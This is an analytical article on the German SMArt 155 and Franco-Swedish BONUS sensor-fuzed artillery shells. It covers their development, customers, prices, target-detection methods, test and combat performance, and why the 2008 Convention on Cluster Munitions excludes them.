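# SMArt 155 and BONUS: sensor-fuzed artillery shells and the debate on autonomous targeting

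## What are SMArt 155 and BONUS, and why were they built?

SMArt 155 and BONUS are artillery shells for destroying tanks and other armoured vehicles at long range. SMArt 155 comes from Germany and BONUS from Sweden and France. Both fit ordinary 155-millimetre guns, the standard heavy artillery of NATO armies, and entered service around 2000. Each is a carrier shell, which opens in flight to release two smaller munitions, called submunitions.

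A gun crew fires either shell much as it would any other, setting a time fuze in the nose and aiming at an area where it expects enemy vehicles. Over the target area, the fuze sets off a small charge that pushes the two submunitions out through the base of the shell. SMArt's submunitions descend under a parachute and BONUS's on small wings, which slow their fall. They turn as they descend, so their sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, by the arms specialist Jenzen-Jones (2021), puts the search area, the ground each submunition can scan on the way down, at 35,000 square metres for SMArt and 32,000 for BONUS. Each is roughly a circle 200 metres across.

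Each submunition carries a stored target profile, a set of readings such as heat and shape that an object must match. When the sensors detect a match, the warhead detonates and drives a slug of metal, called an explosively formed penetrator, down through the vehicle's thin roof armour. If they find no match, the submunition destroys itself. Specialists call it a sensor-fuzed submunition because its own sensors trigger the warhead. The crew decides where and when to fire, but no person selects the particular vehicle to be hit.

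### Tanks beyond the gunners' sight

Gunners at these ranges cannot see their targets. They aim at a reported position, which may be wrong or several minutes old, and an unguided shell lands somewhere around the aim point. That is often accurate enough against troops in the open. But a tank's armour stops most of the fragments from a near miss, so an ordinary high-explosive shell has to land on the tank or very close to it. A moving column may also have left before the shells arrive.

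Western armies in the 1980s urgently wanted artillery that could destroy tanks. EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!* traces this interest to the large number of tanks in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. If artillery could break up armoured formations far behind the front, fewer tanks would reach it.

Armies already had a partial answer, which was to pack a shell with dozens of small unguided submunitions and scatter them over the target. The usual type, the dual-purpose improved conventional munition (DPICM), combines fragments against people with a small charge that can pierce thin armour. Some submunitions always fail to explode, and these duds can go off later when someone picks them up or steps on them, endangering both civilians and the army that fired them. Jenzen-Jones cites a US government count of at least 25 American military personnel killed by unexploded submunitions in the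 1991 Gulf War. Duds also made commanders reluctant to use the weapon. Jenzen-Jones quotes two artillery officers of the US Army's 3rd Division, who reported that the division's use of plain high-explosive shells doubled when it reached the Baghdad area in 2003 because of concern about duds.

A shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions was meant to help with both difficulties. Gunners would only need to get the shell roughly to the right place, because the sensors would make up for the remaining error, and two large, self-destructing submunitions would leave far less behind than dozens of small ones. According to EDR Magazine, the German Army's artillery school estimated that a mission against 18 enemy guns in four groups would take more than 20,000 conventional rounds, either DPICM or high explosive, but fewer than 150 rounds of SMArt 155. The assumptions matter a great deal with a ratio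 this large, and the magazine gives none of them. The German Army had also already bought the shell when it made the estimate. It is still plausible that SMArt 155 would take fewer rounds, because most of the explosive in a conventional barrage lands on empty ground.

The United States had its own version of the idea, SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor), which grew out of a 1970s research programme and also put two sensor-fuzed submunitions in a 155 mm shell. The Army stopped buying it in fiscal year 2000, which left an opening for the two European shells. Jenzen-Jones attributes the decision largely to concerns about reliability and cost.

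### How Germany developed SMArt 155

SMArt stands for *Suchzünder Munition für die Artillerie*, "sensor-fuze munition for the artillery". Sources date the shell's origin differently because they count from different events. The earliest date is 1982, when Diehl, a German arms company that had until then made direct-fire weapons, began to develop sensor-fuzed munitions in general, according to *Rocket Artillery in Future Scenarios, First Answer*, a presentation by a Diehl product manager (Wich, 2007). Work on the shell itself started in 1989, the date that Jenzen-Jones uses.

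The contractor for SMArt 155 is Gesellschaft für Intelligente Wirksysteme, or GIWS ("company for intelligent effect systems"), a joint company in which Diehl and the larger arms maker Rheinmetall each own half. GIWS began full-rate production for the German Army in 1998, and the army first deployed the shell in 2000, according to MilitaryLeak's *GIWS waits for green light on SMArt 155 long range artillery round* (2022). That deployment came eleven years after development began. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991, early in that period.

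Diehl looked for other ways to deliver the submunition. In 2005 it began to develop a version of the American GMLRS guided rocket with four SMArt submunitions in place of the usual payload. In slides from 2007, Wich presented it as a low-risk product that would need only minor changes to the submunition, such as a different parachute.

### How BONUS became a Franco-Swedish project

BONUS stands for "Bofors Nutating Shell", after the Swedish gunmaker Bofors and the wobbling rotation, or nutation, of the falling submunition. Jenzen-Jones dates the first work to the early 1980s. A more exact starting point is early 1985, when Sweden's defence procurement agency opened a project study. The agency's contractors expected to finish development by 1989 and start production in 1990, but by 1990 the expected end of development had slipped to 1992.

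France then joined the project, signing a cooperation protocol with Sweden in June 1992 and a specific agreement on BONUS in Stockholm on 7 March 1993. The French defence minister, Pierre Joxe, presented it as a way to combine the two countries' technologies, and his Swedish counterpart, Anders Björck, called the cooperation historic. The partners planned first deliveries for 1995 but missed that date too. Production began in 1998, and both armies had the shell from 2000, ten years after Sweden had first hoped to produce it.

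Bofors and the French state company GIAT Industries were the original manufacturers of BONUS. Bofors is now part of the British group BAE Systems, and GIAT became Nexter and then KNDS France. The French partner supplies major components for final production at Karlskoga in Sweden, as Shephard Media's *US Army to procure BONUS precision-guided munitions* describes.

The first version of BONUS relied on infrared sensors alone. In 2001 the companies began work on the Mk II, which added newer electronics and a laser sensor that measures an object's height and outline. In 2007 they announced a Mk III, which, according to Jenzen-Jones, was meant to include a remote-firing command. The Mk II remains the version on sale. It has a longer range than the German SMArt 155, partly because it has a base-bleed unit, a small gas generator in the tail that reduces drag. KNDS's *155mm Bonus* gives its range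 from modern, longer-barrelled guns as 35 kilometres, while the defence publisher Janes gives 27.5 kilometres for SMArt 155.

### Buyers, quantities and prices

Germany is the largest customer for SMArt 155, with about 9,000 shells. Switzerland bought about 2,000 under its 2001 armament programme. Greece bought 1,000 in two orders of 500, and Australia ordered an undisclosed number in 2007. Germany has since sent some of its shells to Ukraine.

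Published production totals for the shell conflict. Janes, EDR Magazine and *155mm SMArt*, the product page of General Dynamics, which now markets the shell in the United States, all put the original production run at more than 12,000 rounds. A paper by the German campaign coalition Aktionsbündnis Landmine.de gives a total of 25,000 shells. The lower figure fits the known orders well, since the German, Swiss and Greek purchases add up to 12,000 without Australia's. The higher figure most likely comes from counting submunitions. Twelve thousand shells contain 24,000 submunitions, and Wich reported in April 2007 that Diehl and its partner had made more than 20,000 of them.

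The total of around 25,000 could also include a sale to the United Arab Emirates. Some accounts report that the Emirates bought 11,000 shells, made under licence in the United States, after desert trials in 2005. But General Dynamics names only Germany, Greece, Switzerland and Australia as users, and it would be odd to leave out a customer that had bought more shells than Germany. Unless better evidence of the Emirati sale turns up, 12,000 or slightly more is the figure to use.

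The end date of that first run is also uncertain. EDR Magazine reports that production stopped in 2004, after contracts including Australia's were completed. That cannot be right, because Australia ordered the shell in 2007 and Wich still described it as in production that year.

Britain's role is less clear. In November 2007 the UK Ministry of Defence announced an £83 million contract with GIWS for SMArt 155 (*UK's New Search & Destroy Anti-Armour Weapon*, 2007). The British Army would fire the shell from its AS90 guns, with service expected in 2011. Defense Industry Daily's *BSFM* reported that SMArt 155 had beaten BONUS in the competition and would be the first of five munitions in a £1.5 billion programme to modernise British artillery. In a statement carried by DefenceTalk, Rheinmetall valued the British and Australian orders together at more than €120 million and said it planned a version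 with a new explosive, less prone to accidental detonation, to meet British rules.

Britain does not appear in later lists of users from Janes (2019), Jenzen-Jones (2021), MilitaryLeak (2022) or General Dynamics. These lists may all be based on information from GIWS, the manufacturer, but it would have had good reason to advertise such a large customer, so Britain most probably never brought the shell into service. It is unclear whether the ministry cancelled the contract or accepted some shells and never fielded them.

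BONUS has different customers. BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS munition* lists Finland, France, Norway, Sweden and the United States among the countries that hold it. Saudi Arabia's National Guard ordered 1,000 in 2011, and France has supplied some to Ukraine. After giving up on SADARM, the US Army first bought BONUS in 2018 through NATO's procurement agency. It placed a second order in March 2020 for shells to fire from its M109 and M777 howitzers, according to BAE Systems' *U.S. Army purchases additional 155mm BONUS munitions* (2020). The companies have not published a production total comparable to the one for SMArt.

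The clearest comparison of prices dates from March 2002. Pete Aldridge, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a memo on what smart artillery shells the United States could obtain quickly, and Jenzen-Jones reproduces its figures:

| Shell | Available to the US | Estimated price per shell |
|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 | 1,600 by the end of 2002 | $50,000–60,000 |
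| BONUS | 800 by mid-2003 | $25,000–35,000 |
| SADARM | 348 already in stock | $50,000–60,000 for new production |

These were estimates for purchases that the United States did not make at the time, so they are only a rough guide to the price. The Swiss order provides a check on the SMArt figure. Switzerland budgeted 168 million francs for roughly 2,000 shells, or about 84,000 francs each (close to $50,000 at the 2001 exchange rate), though the budget may have covered more than the shells. The shells were expensive either way, and the case for buying them depended on how many ordinary shells each one would replace.

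### The restart of German production

By the late 2010s Germany's stored shells were nearing the end of their shelf life, and no factory was making new ones. A restart was also attractive because European armies were again preparing for war against a heavily armoured opponent, and because Rheinmetall could offer SMArt 155 as a legal replacement for DPICM. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most munitions of this general kind for its members, covers DPICM but not SMArt 155. GIWS decided in late 2017 to resume production, and EDR Magazine reported considerable interest at the Eurosatory arms fair the following summer.

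SMArt 155 was designed around 1990s electronics, so GIWS could not simply restart production. It planned four phases: identifying discontinued components and finding substitutes, redesigning the shell around them, qualifying the new version with the German procurement office, and manufacturing it. Janes reported in 2019 that GIWS expected qualification between 2022 and 2024 and production for the German Army between 2024 and 2027. Press reports from late 2022 mentioned 10,000 new shells, slightly more than Germany's original purchase.

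The redesign phase should have begun in late 2019, but in March 2022 MilitaryLeak reported that GIWS had finished only the first phase and was still waiting for the contract for the second, which it hoped to receive before the German parliament's summer recess. The original plan allowed about four years between the start of the redesign and the first new shells. A start in mid-2022 would therefore mean delivery in 2026 rather than 2024, unless the war in Ukraine persuaded the government to hurry. It is unclear from public announcements whether new shells have reached the army. Diehl has since won its largest artillery order ever, but for range-extended explosive shells. In the announcement, published by EDR Magazine as *Diehl*, the company mentions SMArt 155 only as an existing product. General Dynamics continues to offer the shell to the US Army and Marine Corps.

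Orders for BONUS have been steadier. Sweden ordered more of the latest version in November 2017, and BAE Systems (2025) announced another Swedish contract in June 2025, the third since 2017. It is worth 600 million kronor, or nearly $62 million, but the company did not say how many shells it covers. Deliveries will run over several years, according to Polygon Journal's *Sweden signs deal for BONUS rounds*.

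## How does a submunition choose its target, and how well does it work?

People make all their decisions about a SMArt 155 or BONUS shot before the shell leaves the gun. A commander receives a report of enemy vehicles and approves the attack. Artillery staff then work out where to aim, how many shells to fire and when each should open, and the gun crew sets the time fuze, loads and fires. After that everything is automatic, and no published description of either shell, as currently sold, includes a way to call off the attack.

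It is less clear who sets the target profile, and when. According to some accounts, the BONUS crew selects it before firing. But BAE Systems lists only a time fuze in its BONUS brochure and says the shell handles like a conventional one, so the profile is probably already in the submunition when the crew receives it. For the proposed rocket version of SMArt, however, Wich (2008) wrote in *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* that users could load new detection software at a depot or on the launcher.

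### From release to detonation

BONUS opens 800 to 2,200 metres above the target area, according to Jenzen-Jones. Two cylinders, each holding a submunition, come out of the shell's base and lose much of the shell's speed and spin. The submunitions then leave the cylinders and unfold wings whose asymmetry keeps them spinning. SMArt's submunitions slow down first with a ballute (a small inflating brake) and then with a parachute.

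The sensor points down at an angle, so its line of sight traces a circle on the ground as the submunition turns. The circle shrinks as the submunition falls, making the path a narrowing spiral. Meanwhile, a processor compares the sensor readings with the target profile.

*A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, describes the last step as a test of confidence. If the readings match the profile closely enough, the fuze stays armed and the warhead can fire; otherwise, the submunition destroys itself at a set height. The designers therefore have to decide how close a match to require. A lenient setting would detect more tanks under camouflage nets, but it would also mistake more other objects for tanks. Neither manufacturer has published its setting or a rate of false detections.

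Both types attack the first match they find. Wich states that SMArt's warhead fires on the sensor's first pass over a target, and BAE Systems describes BONUS as attacking as soon as it locates one. The sensor scans in an inward spiral, so it reaches a vehicle near the edge of the circle before one in the middle. A submunition that comes down directly over the intended tank could therefore hit something else 80 metres away. The two submunitions from a shell search independently, and the published descriptions include no mechanism to prevent both from firing at the same vehicle.

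If SMArt finds no match, its radar measures the distance to the ground and triggers self-destruction at a set height, with the fading battery as a backup trigger. BONUS destroys itself after a set time or when it hits the ground. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead still forms its metal slug during self-destruction and, if so, where the slug goes. The manufacturers have not answered this publicly.

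### What the sensors measure

| | SMArt 155 | BONUS Mk II |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Parachute | Small wings, 45 metres per second |
| Heat sensing | Infrared | Infrared in several bands |
| Other sensing | Millimetre-wave radar and radiometer | Laser that measures height and outline |
| Height at start of search | About 150 metres | About 175 metres (calculated below) |
| Search area | 35,000 square metres | 32,000 square metres |

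Infrared sensors pick out objects that are warmer or cooler than the ground around them, such as a tank with its engine running. On their own they are fairly easy to fool, since a fire is also hot. The second kind of sensor is meant to rule out such false targets.

SMArt also has a radar and a radiometer that use millimetre waves, which are very short radio waves (94 gigahertz). The radar sends out a signal and measures the reflection, while the radiometer picks up natural radiation, in which bare metal looks cold because it reflects the sky. Millimetre waves pass through fog and smoke better than infrared does. BONUS Mk II uses a laser instead of millimetre waves. The submunition rejects anything too high, too low or too wide, and its warhead fires only if the shape and the infrared signal both fit the target profile.

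A parachute allows a simpler design and a slower scan, but the wind can carry the submunition off course and the people below have longer to react. BONUS uses wings instead. It drifts less but falls faster, so its sensors have less time to search.

### How much ground one submunition covers

According to BAE Systems, a BONUS submunition falls at 45 metres per second and spins 15 times per second, so it drops 3 metres with each turn. Jenzen-Jones puts the search at less than four seconds, so the submunition makes fewer than 60 turns and falls less than 180 metres while searching.

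A search area of 32,000 square metres equals a circle with a radius of about 100 metres (√(32,000/π) ≈ 101). The sensor points 30 degrees from the submunition's spin axis. If that axis is vertical, the line of sight meets the ground 100 metres out when the submunition is at a height of 100/tan 30°, or about 173 metres. The submunition falls that far in 3.85 seconds, which agrees well with the published search time.

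From that height, the edge of the circle is 200 metres away, which is also the maximum range Jenzen-Jones gives for the warhead. The search apparently begins as soon as the ground in view comes within the warhead's range. These figures describe a coherent design, but they all come from the manufacturers, so their agreement does not prove that the shell performs as advertised.

By the same calculation, the radius of the scanned circle shrinks by about 1.7 metres with each turn. That is roughly half the width of a tank, so the scan cannot miss a tank between two turns. At the outer edge, the line of sight crosses the ground at more than 9 kilometres per second and passes over a seven-metre tank in less than a thousandth of a second. The slug travels at more than 2,000 metres per second and then takes at most a tenth of a second to arrive, during which a vehicle driving at 36 kilometres per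 hour moves at most one metre.

Target movement is a much bigger problem before the search begins. The same vehicle drives 100 metres, the full radius of the search circle, in ten seconds. Falling at 45 metres per second, BONUS takes about 14 seconds to reach the start of its search from its lowest release height, and 45 seconds from its highest. The shell's flight can add a minute or more at long range. A crew therefore needs a stationary target, a good prediction of where a moving one will be, or a column long enough that part of it will still be in the circle.

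SMArt's search area of 35,000 square metres is a circle with a radius of about 106 metres. To cover it from 150 metres up, the sensor would have to look out at about 35 degrees from vertical. *SMArt 155*, the American marketing brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, recommends the shell for targets whose position is known only roughly. For a single vehicle, the combined error in the reported position, the aim and the wind correction has to be within about 100 metres.

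### Which vehicles fit the profile

A target profile is best at ruling out objects that differ physically from armoured vehicles, such as a house, which is too large, or a campfire, which has the wrong shape. Vehicles of similar size with hot engines, such as heavy lorries and construction machines, are harder to rule out.

BAE Systems lists armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns, infantry fighting vehicles and main battle tanks as targets for BONUS. These vary in height and outline, so a profile broad enough to match all of them is likely to match some civilian vehicles too. SMArt's makers also had a commercial reason to cover a wide range of targets. In 2008 Wich was promoting it as a replacement for DPICM, the older scatter munition, and in his slides he emphasised its effect on lightly armoured vehicles as well as tanks.

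In a 2009 guide, GICHD judged that submunitions of this kind had only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles. The judgement covered the whole class, in which GICHD included both BONUS and SMArt. Jenzen-Jones, citing the guide, applies the judgement to older models and believes that recent ones do better, but he accepts that most existing examples have the limitation. Neither source gives results from tests with civilian vehicles.

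A strike in Ukraine shows that SMArt's target profile covers more than tanks. In July 2022 a SMArt submunition hit a Russian Pantsir-S1, an air-defence system usually mounted on an eight-wheeled lorry. The Pantsir was a legitimate military target, and its gun and missile turret makes it look quite unlike a goods lorry from above, but it also lacks the low, wide shape of a tank.

Heat and shape alone can't establish a vehicle's nationality, whether a military vehicle is in civilian use or whether a crew has surrendered. A white flag, for example, doesn't change a tank's outline. No published description of either shell includes a way to recognise any of these things. Armies can use electronic identification to address the nationality problem, and Jenzen-Jones notes that the latest Russian submunitions of this type can work with a friend-or-foe system. He lists no such feature for SMArt or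 BONUS.

Because the submunition cannot recognise friendly vehicles, gunners protect their own side mainly by keeping it away from the target, a precaution civilians usually do not know to take. For SADARM, a similar American shell, *Observations from Iraq* (Torrance and Nicolle, 2003) gives a "danger close" distance, inside which firing near friendly troops needs special care, of two kilometres, compared with 600 metres for ordinary artillery shells. Stray shells and wind drift probably account for part of the difference, but the submunition's inability to recognise American vehicles is also a good reason for a wide margin.

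An enemy can also build decoys to fit the target profile. Wich claims that SMArt resists them, and Jenzen-Jones mentions reports that it coped well with countermeasures in tests, but neither gives figures.

### Test results

BAE Systems promises at least one hit per BONUS shell, meaning that at least half of the submunitions hit something. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems claims excellent accuracy for SMArt but gives no number. Neither company states the range, the weather or the number of vehicles in the target area for its claim, and any of these could change the result a great deal.

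Much better data exist for SADARM, because American auditors and test officials published its failures. It had a parachute and the same three types of sensor as SMArt, but it searched a circle only about 150 metres across, half the area SMArt searches. The US Army cut the programme short, partly because of poor reliability. SADARM's results therefore probably understate what SMArt and BONUS can do, but they show where a weapon of this design tends to fail.

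*Sense and Destroy Armor* (1993), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that only 7 of 46 submunitions worked properly in early reliability tests, which began in February 1992. The Army identified 39 causes of failure and concluded by the following spring that it had fixed them all. In June 1993 it began a larger test, which required 24 hits from 72 submunitions, but stopped after firing 42. Nine had hit a target, eight had missed by less than ten feet and six had missed by more than twenty. Twelve had destroyed themselves on the ground, and seven were duds. The testers had arranged the vehicles so that every submunition would pass over two or three, so all 42 should have fired at one.

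Few of these failures involved mistaking one object for another. Parachutes opened late, submunitions collided with each other after release, and electrical faults left some inoperative on the ground. The Army team attributed about ten failures to the millimetre-wave sensor, though some of these may also have begun with a collision.

SADARM's results improved after a redesign. DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, the Pentagon operational test office's assessment for fiscal year 1998, gives 11 hits from 13 shells in 1994. Those shells carried 26 submunitions, so the hit rate was 42 per cent. Some later accounts mistakenly give 11 hits from 13 submunitions, or 85 per cent. According to Inside Defense, the manufacturer, Aerojet, announced a better result from another test, 16 hits from 12 shells.

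| SADARM firings | Range | Submunitions | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | Mixed | 42 | 9 | 21% |
| 1994 | About 15 km | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| Spring 1996 | 18 km | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Iraq, 2003 (combat) | Not published | 216 | 48 vehicles | 22% |

In August 1998 the Army tested SADARM under more realistic conditions in Alaska. Soldiers fired 120 shells at real vehicles 19.4 kilometres away, using their normal equipment to calculate the aim. They achieved fewer kills than required, and DOT&E concluded that SADARM was "not operationally effective".

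DOT&E was considering three explanations. The first was that the submunitions were less reliable at long range. At 18 kilometres, 44 per cent worked, compared with 73 per cent at 15 kilometres and a requirement of 80 per cent. The second was that the targets had realistic protection, such as nets and earth banks in the earlier trials. The third was the wind. Engineers in the earlier trials had aimed using wind measurements from the target area. The soldiers in Alaska had only measurements from near their guns, as they would in a war, and some submunitions drifted away from the vehicles.

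The wind result probably also applies to SMArt, which hangs from a parachute too, and to a lesser degree to BONUS. A submunition's sensors also can't find the target if the shell releases it over the wrong area. In a 1997 test, one SADARM shell fell six kilometres short of its target. The Army traced the fault to the joint between the shell's base and body and corrected it. DOT&E found no meaningful weakness in the warhead after about 30 hits on vehicles in the 1997 trials.

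### Combat in Iraq and Ukraine

American gunners first used SADARM in combat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Torrance and Nicolle, who served in the artillery of the 3rd Infantry Division, report that 108 shells were fired and 48 vehicles destroyed. With two submunitions per shell, that is a success rate of 22 per cent per submunition, almost the same as in the failed test of June 1993. The count comes from the unit that fired the shells, and other accounts give the number fired as 121.

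The officers were nevertheless enthusiastic. Their battalions fired two to four shells at stationary vehicles, and commanders began to ask for SADARM in place of massed artillery. This makes sense despite the low hit rate, because one kill for every two or three shells is far better than ordinary shells achieve against individual armoured vehicles. The officers complained about the two-kilometre safety distance, strong winds and temperature inversions, in which a layer of warm air lies over cooler air.

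France was the first country to report using BONUS in combat. On 3 December 2018 a French artillery detachment in Iraq fired four shells at an Islamic State convoy and reported eight vehicles destroyed. Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021 that neither BONUS nor SMArt had seen combat, but he most likely missed the French announcement, which came almost three years earlier and included the date and the unit.

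The French result is harder to accept in full. Four shells carry eight submunitions, so all eight would have had to work and each find a different vehicle. That is possible with a tightly spaced convoy in open desert, but some vehicles may have caught fire from those next to them, or observers may have counted damaged vehicles as destroyed. The Islamic State had few armoured vehicles left by late 2018. If the convoy consisted of pickups and lorries, the strike would also be evidence that BONUS attacks the types of vehicles that civilians drive.

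Ukraine has used both shells since 2022. Much of the public evidence on their performance comes from individual strikes. In July 2024, for example, BONUS destroyed a T-90M, one of Russia's most modern tanks, near Robotyne. These strikes show that the shells can defeat current armour in combat, but a hit rate cannot be calculated from them because armies publicise hits far more often than misses and the number of shells fired is not public.

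The most useful account, because it gives the number of shells fired, is in Watling and Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 by the London defence institute RUSI. The paper describes five BONUS shells, carrying ten submunitions, fired at a platoon of three Russian tanks. All three tanks were out of action within two minutes. That is a hit rate of 30 per cent, though with only three targets it could not have been higher unless two submunitions hit the same tank. Watling and Reynolds present the paper as field notes from visits to Ukrainian brigades, so a unit may have remembered this episode because it went well.

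The combat reports make it very likely that both shells work, and that a few of them can do what would otherwise take a long bombardment. They do not support the manufacturer's figure of one hit per BONUS shell as a general average. That figure may hold for stationary vehicles in the open when their position is known accurately and there is little wind. A lower rate seems more likely in ordinary use, given how far SADARM's results fell once soldiers did the aiming.

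There is even less evidence on duds. The 1993 SADARM test left 17 per cent of submunitions unexploded, and a Human Rights Watch researcher photographed a SADARM submunition that had failed to function in Iraq in 2003. No comparable count is public for SMArt or BONUS. The makers cite their backup self-destruct mechanisms, but an electrical fault can disable both a mechanism and its backup, as happened with SADARM. Users' impressions are also unreliable. An American air controller reported a "zero dud rate" in Iraq for the CBU-105, a bomb with 40 sensor-fuzed submunitions, but Jenzen-Jones finds that evidence from its use in the field clearly contradicts this.

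## Why does the Convention on Cluster Munitions not ban them?

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. SMArt 155 and BONUS remain legal because they fall outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition. The definition is based on a weapon's design and names no products.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions, 2008) defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. SMArt and BONUS both fit that description and would be banned if the definition had no exclusions. Some exclusions cover munitions such as smoke shells, flares and air-defence weapons. The two shells are exempt under another, Article 2(2)(c), which excludes any munition that meets five conditions.

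### The five conditions

A munition has to meet all five. Jenzen-Jones applies them to several weapons, including the American CBU-105 bomb:

| Condition | SMArt 155 | BONUS Mk II | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | About 6–7 kg | 6.5 kg | 3.4 kg |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes |
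| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status under the CCM | Not a cluster munition | Not a cluster munition | Cluster munition |

The self-destruction mechanism must be in addition to the main fuze. Self-deactivation means permanently using up a part the munition needs to work, such as its battery. The treaty creates no body to certify either feature, so each government judges its own weapons, relying largely on the manufacturers' descriptions.

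Jenzen-Jones's specifications wrongly list a SMArt submunition at 36–37 kilograms. Each shell carries two, which at that weight would be far heavier than the complete shell, at 47.3 kilograms. The 6–7 kilograms in his legal assessment is the figure to use.

The limit on the number of submunitions applies to the whole munition. Diehl's proposed rocket version of SMArt, with four submunitions, would be within the limit, but a bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions would exceed it.

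The CBU-105 fails the treaty's criteria for exclusion only on the number and weight of its submunitions. It releases ten canisters, each of which releases four submunitions called Skeets. A Skeet that finds no target destroys itself after eight seconds or at about 15 metres above the ground, and if that fails, its battery is meant to run out within minutes. The bomb also has a guidance kit, which neither shell has. Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons he examined, but the carrier's accuracy is not part of the treaty's definition.

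The bomb's manufacturer, Textron, maintains that the Skeets are not submunitions. If only the canisters counted as submunitions, the bomb might fall outside the treaty's definition of a cluster munition, because each canister weighs 29 kilograms and the treaty covers submunitions under 20. Jenzen-Jones rightly rejects this reading. The treaty defines an explosive submunition as a munition that is released by a larger one and works by detonating an explosive charge, and the Skeet meets both conditions.

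He is more lenient towards the Skeet on the third condition, which requires it to engage a single object. The Skeet's warhead fires a main slug surrounded by 16 smaller ones, which can hit people and unarmoured vehicles near the target, so it is doubtful that it meets this condition. The bomb would fail the Convention's test even without this point.

### From the German paper to the Dublin conference

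Two years before the treaty, Germany proposed a definition of cluster munitions that left out shells like SMArt. Its *German Understanding of Cluster Munitions* (2006) was a one-page paper for a meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an older treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. It lists two characteristic faults of cluster munitions: they cannot detect targets for themselves, and they usually leave many dangerous duds. It expressly excludes "sensor-fused ammunition with an autonomous target detection capability".

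Germany had an obvious interest in this wording, as the maker and largest buyer of SMArt 155. Under the German approach, such a shell would never have counted as a cluster munition. The CCM instead starts by covering every weapon that releases small explosive submunitions, and a weapon must then qualify for exclusion.

The CCW talks made little progress, and in February 2007 Norway gathered governments in Oslo to begin a separate process. They promised to ban, by the end of 2008, cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase left open whether any cluster munitions would remain legal. Many developing countries, including some that lived with unexploded submunitions, wanted no exclusions from the ban. A group of mostly European governments, with allies such as Australia, Canada and Japan, wanted to keep weapons that it regarded as more reliable or more accurate.

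According to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the negotiations written for the UN's disarmament research institute, the idea of a weight limit came from Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist. Dullum raised it at a conference in Wellington in February 2008 as a way to simplify the definition and close loopholes. French military advisers in the audience saw that an upper weight limit would also exclude the heavy submunitions of APACHE, a runway-attack weapon that France wanted to keep. France also wanted to keep BONUS, which an internal review had identified as a partial replacement for the cluster munitions it might have to give up. Norway also wanted such shells to stay legal, and the two governments began to work together.

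### How the clause took shape

The Dublin conference opened on 19 May 2008 with 107 governments taking part. Don MacKay, a New Zealand ambassador, led the talks on the definition. He asked supporters of each exclusion to show that their weapon would not cause the known humanitarian problems, and asked opponents what harm they expected from it. By the end of the first week he had a draft with four conditions and no weight limit. It limited the number of submunitions to fewer than ten, required both electronic safety features, and required each submunition to "locate and engage a point target within a pre-defined area".

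The Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that governments still disagreed about this draft on 26 May. Germany wanted to ban munitions that attack an area and allow those that attack a point target, and it worried that the draft's reference to "area effect" blurred this distinction. It also suggested adding the word "all" to make clear that a munition had to meet every condition. Norway, supported by France, Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argued for a weight limit as a further condition. Finland opposed limits on weight and number because it thought they would not keep up with technology.

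About a dozen governments, including Mexico, Costa Rica, Zambia and Honduras, opposed the clause or wanted to delete it. Several were still willing to negotiate. Lebanon, for instance, had co-sponsored the proposal to delete the clause but said deletion was not a red line.

The conference's president, the Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, held more than 30 private meetings the next afternoon and evening. After midnight he and his team settled the remaining questions, including the minimum weight, which they set at four kilograms. The *draft Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions, 2008) went to delegates that morning with all five conditions in their final form. "Point target", which Morocco had called too vague, had become "a single target object".

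O'Ceallaigh presented the draft as a package and refused to reopen the clause. The African group, which would have preferred a stronger treaty, accepted the draft that afternoon on the understanding that nobody else would seek changes. Jamaica still thought the clause should not be there but accepted it because states could review it later. Spain said that some of the arguments for exclusions were not made for humanitarian reasons.

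The compromise also divided the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main alliance of campaign groups. Its slogan in Dublin was "no exceptions, no delays and no loopholes", and some members accused their negotiators of conceding too much. But the negotiators thought they had won more than they could have hoped for. They had argued that the defining feature of a cluster munition is that it spreads explosive force over an area, which supported banning nearly everything except shells like SMArt. The final text banned British, Spanish and Swedish weapons that their owners had expected to keep, including Britain's M85 submunition, which had a self-destruct device.

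The negotiators had the better case, because a complete ban would have covered two more types of shell but might have kept some of the governments with the largest European stocks of cluster munitions out of the treaty. Britain, France and Germany all agreed in Dublin to give up theirs.

O'Ceallaigh overstated the result, however. According to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), he told delegates that the definition prohibited all cluster munitions ever used in armed conflict. American gunners had fired SADARM in Iraq five years earlier, and Jenzen-Jones finds that it meets all five conditions, so the claim is true only if SADARM is not considered a cluster munition.

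### Are the limits arbitrary?

Spain called the limit of ten arbitrary, and Venezuela wanted hard evidence for the conditions. Jenzen-Jones quotes McGrath, who argued in 2009 that neither number nor weight "can be shown to avoid indiscriminate area effects" or to reduce the risk from duds.

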